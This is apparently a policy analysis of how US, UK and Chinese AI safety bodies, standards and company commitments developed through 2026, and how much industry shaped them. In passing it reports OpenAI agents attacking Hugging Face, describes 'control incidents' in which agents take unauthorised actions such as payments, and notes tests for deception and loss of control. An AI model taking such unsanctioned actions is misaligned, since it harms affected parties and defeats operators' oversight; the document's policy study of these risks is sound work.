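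On 16 October the US institute, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published their ten practices on AI incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes their central definition, under which a "control incident" occurs when an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant action that nobody instructed it to take. The agencies regard an action as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, so the definition covers agents that depart from their task on their own. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission.

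The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. They recommend that developers give each agent only the access it needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, use outside auditors and be able to shut the agent down quickly. They also advise developers to assess the risks before starting a training run or evaluation, and to start or resume it only when the developer's leadership is satisfied.

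That last practice comes closest to a structural constraint, because a company following it would not proceed under certain conditions. But the company's own leaders, who are under commercial pressure to continue, decide whether those conditions apply, and ignoring the advice breaks no law. If the company needed an outside inspector's approval instead, the practice would be a licensing system.

The July incidents cannot fully explain the practices. NIST had held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May, and the Action Plan had recommended work on incident response a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The incidents probably made the subject more urgent and may have prompted the new consortium group. NIST's other projects that summer were also about measurement or the use of AI, such as a testbed that evaluates models on data withheld from their developers.

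Congress had passed no binding rules for frontier developers by December, but that could change when Democrats take over the majority in January 2027. After the November elections, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, urged the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

The US institute had also stopped publishing its research, so the public would not know if it were privately studying, for example, how to verify a computing cap. There is no sign of such a study in its public guidance, the consortium's known groups or the government's statements. OpenAI's request for more money for the institute had not visibly succeeded by November.

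### What London did

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister for his view of the Hugging Face incident. She asked whether Britain's reporting requirements for such incidents were adequate, how confident ministers were in developers' own testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough or ministers were considering new legal requirements.

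Ministers had offered no binding answer by the end of November. The UK institute responded to the incidents within its existing field by tightening its own test security and continuing its work on monitoring agents. None of the work it announced was about verifying a pause in training.

The institute's alignment fund took about seven months to make its first grants after launching, so a programme on limits begun in September might have had nothing to publish by December. But ministers can change a remit quickly, as Kyle did with one speech and Lutnick with one press release. If either government had wanted its institute to study limits, it had time to say so.

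This counts against a simple version of the industry-influence explanation, in which institutes do whatever developers ask. It counts less against a version in which developers asked for rules in public while telling officials that they were content with voluntary arrangements. Signing the accord would be consistent with that. The companies' correspondence with ministers from August to October 2026 would show whether they also asked for rules in private.

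### Do calls for limits serve the leading firms?

Rules can protect the companies that are already ahead. If one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both must stop training for a year, the leader is still six months ahead when the pause ends, and it has spent the year selling the best model on the market without paying to train the next one. If only the leader stopped, the rival would overtake it. Anthropic and OpenAI support a pause only if all the well-resourced companies stop together, which would preserve their position.

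However, someone who sincerely feared the technology would set the same condition, because a pause by one company leaves the others free to build the dangerous system. So we can't infer from the condition which motive the companies have. Both may well believe in the danger and also see the commercial advantage.

National rules could also benefit developers by replacing state laws. OpenAI proposed in 2025 that cooperation with the federal government should relieve companies of state AI laws, and Illinois will start requiring audits in 2028. A weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws would leave developers with fewer obligations than they would otherwise have, even if it were mandatory, while a federal minimum that let states go further would not. Whether a developer wants national rules to replace state laws is therefore more informative than whether it calls for those rules to be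 mandatory.

Regulation can burden either small companies or the leading developers, depending on its design. A small company would struggle to pay for audits that OpenAI can easily afford, but a law that applied only above a high computing threshold would exempt small companies and apply mainly to the leading developers. A power to block releases would also place the greatest burden on the developers with the most advanced models to release. If OpenAI or Anthropic backed a high threshold, a regulator that could refuse its next model, and the survival of stricter state laws, it would be hard to argue that the company was acting out of self-interest.

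Either company could show that it was serious about verifiable limits without waiting for a legislature. Both already back the British fund for alignment research. Either could offer similar funding for research on verifying a pause, with public officials choosing the projects, or publicly ask an institute to study the subject. There seems to be no record that either had done so by December 2026.

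## How does industry take part in China's AI safety institutions?

No company belongs to China's official counterpart to the US and UK institutes. Chinese developers instead make safety promises through an industry alliance, register their models for a state testing programme and work with government bodies on the guidance that feeds into national standards.

China also has binding rules on AI services, so its government depends less on developers' goodwill than the British government does. If Chinese public bodies also concentrate on testing models, reliance on voluntary access can't fully explain why the British and American institutes do.

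### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) held its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The other two, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), are think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

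CnAISDA is mainly a diplomatic body. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, drew on dozens of interviews and found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, or that it would test models itself. Its phone number and address are Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. China was not among the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes, which formed a few months before CnAISDA, and CnAISDA gave other countries' institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to.

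Singer and colleagues credit the creation of China's AI safety institute to a small group of scientists and policy experts with good government connections, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed during 2024 to become the institute, and forming it as a network of existing bodies meant the government did not have to choose between them. Singer and colleagues name no company among the founders.

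CnAISDA's relation to the ministries is unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support but did not say from which part of the government. Singer and colleagues thought the sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In July 2025 the head of one of the commission's centres spoke at a CnAISDA session in Shanghai, which is consistent with that guess but does not confirm it.

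Industry has indirect links to CnAISDA. CCID coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and Singer and colleagues suggest CCID may have been included to balance the members most worried about safety. CAICT provides the secretariat of the main AI industry alliance. Either could pass on companies' views, but developers such as Alibaba have no seat.

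Fu, CnAISDA's best-known advocate, argued that open-source models can be safer than closed ones because outsiders can find their faults. That position suits Chinese companies, which lead the world in releasing open-source models. But the government has its own reasons to favor them. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that popular open models give China a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Fu's argument therefore did not necessarily come from the companies.

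CnAISDA may already be losing its role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that a planned world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main international vehicle. China established the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. There seems to be no public statement on what this means for CnAISDA.

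### What the companies promised

Companies make their safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that the industry ministry guides. The alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 initial signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax, DeepSeek and two state-owned telecoms groups, China Telecom and China Mobile. The English translation mistakenly calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest". Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, is not on the list.

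The signatories made six promises:

1. appoint a safety leader and team, and set baselines for acceptable risk;
2. red-team models before releasing or updating them;
3. protect training data and users' data;
4. secure the hardware and software that run their systems;
5. disclose what their models can do, their limits and their risks;
6. research the safety of frontier uses such as AI agents and robots, and publish the findings.

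Under the Chinese commitments, each company sets its own baseline, which need only be "realistic", and none promises to hold back a model that does badly in a test. The commitment on testing lists industry, education, health care, finance and law as areas to examine, but not weapons. The international commitments that developers made in Seoul in May 2024 were stricter in one respect, because signatories agreed to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Zhipu signed the international commitments in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed them the following year. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have made only the Chinese commitments, unless they signed the international ones later.

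*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) presents the similarity between Chinese and Western companies' promises as convergence. It also describes the Chinese text as a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, so some of the similarity is probably borrowing. The similarity would be stronger evidence that companies everywhere want the same things if the two sets of promises had arisen separately.

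#### The 2025 revision

On 26 July 2025 CAICT released a new version with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. CAICT described two additions, on international cooperation and frontier risks, in its announcement (reposted by the security news site Secrss, 2025). The companies would now also assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations.

In 2024 the companies promised to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The 2025 version mentions none of these. It adds misuse but drops loss of control, even though several scientists behind CnAISDA had warned publicly about loss of control. CAICT gave no reason for the cut. A company selling agents would have welcomed it, but officials may have thought the risk remote. A few months later a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT itself, called loss of control a medium-to-low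 priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

CAICT published the 2025 framework without a list of signatories. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments. That may be a misunderstanding, because the second round could have been the alliance's plan for its own follow-up work, which companies had no reason to sign. The number of committed companies was still 17 in February 2026, according to *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026). That month, 13 companies signed a separate set of commitments on AI agents.

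CAICT said it would encourage companies to keep their promises through disclosure and testing. Some signatories, reportedly including DeepSeek, have described what they are doing, but a company's account of its own compliance is weak evidence, and its release decisions are more informative.

#### Zhipu and GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at hacking as the leading American ones. It delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Under the first commitment, signatories should take "appropriate" safety measures when they release open models, and a delay would count as one. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu conceded it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. A delay gives defenders time to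 repair their software but offers no protection after the release.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used an earlier Zhipu model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, after safeguards prevented American models from helping.

In October 2025, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and lists no other company leader as a signatory. Signing carried little risk for him, since no government was about to impose the ban. Still, it shows that a Chinese developer's public position can go beyond support for testing.

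### State testers, and a laboratory that builds models

Other bodies do the testing that CnAISDA doesn't. Before CnAISDA existed, Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024) identified government-linked institutions doing work similar to that of the American and British institutes.

CAICT runs the most systematic programme. Its AI Safety Benchmark, launched in 2024, tests what models say, how well they withstand attacks and how safe applications are. Companies register to take part and receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. They can show these certificates to customers, which gives them a commercial reason to volunteer. Unlike CAICT, the UK institute refuses to issue certificates.

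CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, so companies can advertise their successes while outsiders can't see who failed. In early 2026 CAICT found that AI agents running on personal devices seldom produced harmful content but often failed to refuse malicious tasks. Earlier, it had found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

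On 10 February 2026 CAICT released a second version of the benchmark. It added deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, which brings its subjects much closer to the British institute's. But CAICT hasn't tested for most of these yet. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, its published results in 2025 covered only hallucinations and coding security, a narrower range than in 2024, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects. CAICT has not explained the gap. Companies might be reluctant to volunteer for a deception test because even a pass would be hard to advertise, and the tests are also hard to design.

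The Shanghai AI Laboratory is unusual because it both builds models (the Intern series) and tests them. It is also a member of CnAISDA, and its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the national standards group on AI safety. The laboratory has no shareholders, but a standard that its own models could not meet would still harm its reputation.

The arrangement also lets the laboratory's researchers examine every stage of a model's training, which outside testers cannot do. They don't need a company's permission to study how a dangerous ability appears, but the models they study may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

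Local governments have institutes too. A municipal industry bureau supervises the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which a page from Beijing Normal University's Liu Chao Lab describes as a link between research, industry self-regulation and government oversight. In 2026 the institute released a tool for auditing the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China. The institute is not a member of CnAISDA, although its director, Zeng Yi, helped build the association.

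Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear. Concordia AI's risk-monitoring platform gives outsiders some independent check. A May 2026 summary of its findings on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### Companies and national standards

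Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes most of China's AI safety standards. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In September 2025, it published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework with the national computer emergency team. The framework is not binding, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) says it may preview later standards and regulations.

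Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that officials drafted version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework with research organisations and "leading enterprises", but names none of them. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that TC260, the standards committee that published the framework, also invited experts to help write a follow-on standard for grading AI applications by risk. TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026.

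The committee set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Besides Zhou, its leaders come from the emergency team, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. None of them works for a commercial developer. Company engineers may well be ordinary members, but no public list seems to show which companies draft the standards. NIST, by contrast, published its consortium's member list.

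Companies' influence is a little easier to see at an earlier stage. In September 2025 China Telecom, Huawei and Ant Group published a white paper on the security of AI agents with several universities and the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). Six months later an official from the same police institute became a vice-chair of the standards group, and agent safety was among the group's priorities for 2026. The white paper may have helped, but agent safety would have been a priority anyway because three government bodies had issued warnings about OpenClaw in the meantime.

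Companies and officials also meet in an AI committee of the China Cyberspace Security Association. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei helped start it, and its first 58 members included the national emergency response centre and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*. The committee is the closest Chinese equivalent to the US consortium's mixed membership, although companies appear to have started it.

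#### What happened to the binding rules

China's government has changed binding rules in companies' favour between the draft and the final text at least twice. In July 2023 it softened its draft rules on generative AI and gave development the same weight as safety. Singer and colleagues attribute this to the leadership's wish to revive the economy after the Covid lockdowns.

The second case is the rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 for AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a human personality. The final text left out duties that industry would have found hard to carry out, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The rules still restrict companies by banning AI partners for minors. Any platform hosting such chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users must also submit a security assessment, AI Under Heaven reports.

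These changes may result from successful lobbying, but the government may also have made them without industry pressure because it wanted a strong AI industry.

### How much of the agenda is evaluation?

The bodies' stated priorities differ more than those of the American and British institutes.

| Body and document | Stated priorities | Place of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA, launch document, 2025 | A global framework centred on the United Nations, preventing misuse, warning thresholds for catastrophic risks, shared research, help for developing countries | Minor, though thresholds would need tests |
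| Industry promises, July 2025 | Risk management, testing, data, infrastructure, disclosure, frontier research, international cooperation | One promise of seven |
| CAICT, second benchmark, 2026 | Content, attacks, applications, frontier risks, particular industries, agents | All of it |
| TC260 working group, 2026 | Grading applications, assessing companies' security capabilities, AI companions, agents, safeguards, data protection | Two priorities of six |

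Evaluation appears in every row but dominates only at CAICT. Chinese standards writers focus more on how companies should run and protect their services. In most of that work they assume the product will be sold, so it is no more of a structural constraint than testing is.

Chinese institutions give some attention to limits on AI. CnAISDA said in its launch document that it wanted the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* reports that TC260's framework has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's order. The tier does not cap these systems, but a government would need one to apply a cap to the right models.

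Two legal scholars at Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess open-source models, with stricter handling of those that could do serious harm if they spread. Industry would take part in the centre. By late October 2026, China had introduced new AI export controls, but in Concordia AI's interpretation these would not end the release of open weights.

### Testing under a government that can give orders

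Chinese regulators began making rules before the science of evaluating AI had matured. Since 2023 they have required providers of generative AI to carry out security assessments, mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of models' answers. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that technical standards now include political requirements as well. Because this testing enforces a binding rule, a company that fails can't simply launch anyway.

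China relies mostly on voluntary commitments and opt-in tests to address biological weapons, deception and loss of control. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's forum, describes the requirements on foundation models as modest. So the government dictates what chatbots may say but mostly leaves companies to choose whether to address the dangers that the British institute studies. A lack of power over companies does not easily explain this difference.

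Of the four explanations for a matching agenda, ministerial choice fits this difference best. The Communist Party cares enough about political control to justify compulsion, but until recently it seems to have cared less about catastrophic risk than about growth. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's aims for AI also constrain what companies and scientists can do, so developers are less likely to have set the agenda alone.

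The choice of frontier tests has more to do with shared ideas. Chinese scientists attended the Bletchley summit, signed international warnings about extinction and wrote papers with Western colleagues before CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark. Chinese experts had also seen the British and American institutes start with evaluation, so China is poor evidence that anyone facing the problem would independently start there.

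There is little direct evidence that developers influence China's AI safety institutions. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in 2026 that people in the industry were still mainly concerned with American chip restrictions, registering their models with regulators, content rules and copyright. Companies with those concerns probably didn't press CAICT to test for deception, but they may have helped keep such tests voluntary. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, and a developer with that kind of access doesn't need a committee seat to reach top officials.

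It is unclear from the public record how much such contacts matter. There seems to be no Chinese equivalent of the Frontier Model Forum's letter to NIST, and no one has published the working group's minutes or the reasons for dropping bias and loss of control from the 2025 promises. Silence from Chinese companies is also weaker evidence that they are satisfied than silence from American companies would be, because a public quarrel with a regulator could do a Chinese company far more harm.

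The government's priorities are shifting. In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about AI systems escaping human control, apparently for the first time, and by September the internet regulator had also raised the subject. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. According to Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, Liang and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie had publicly stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment by September. Neither appears to have asked for a rule letting the state refuse a release.
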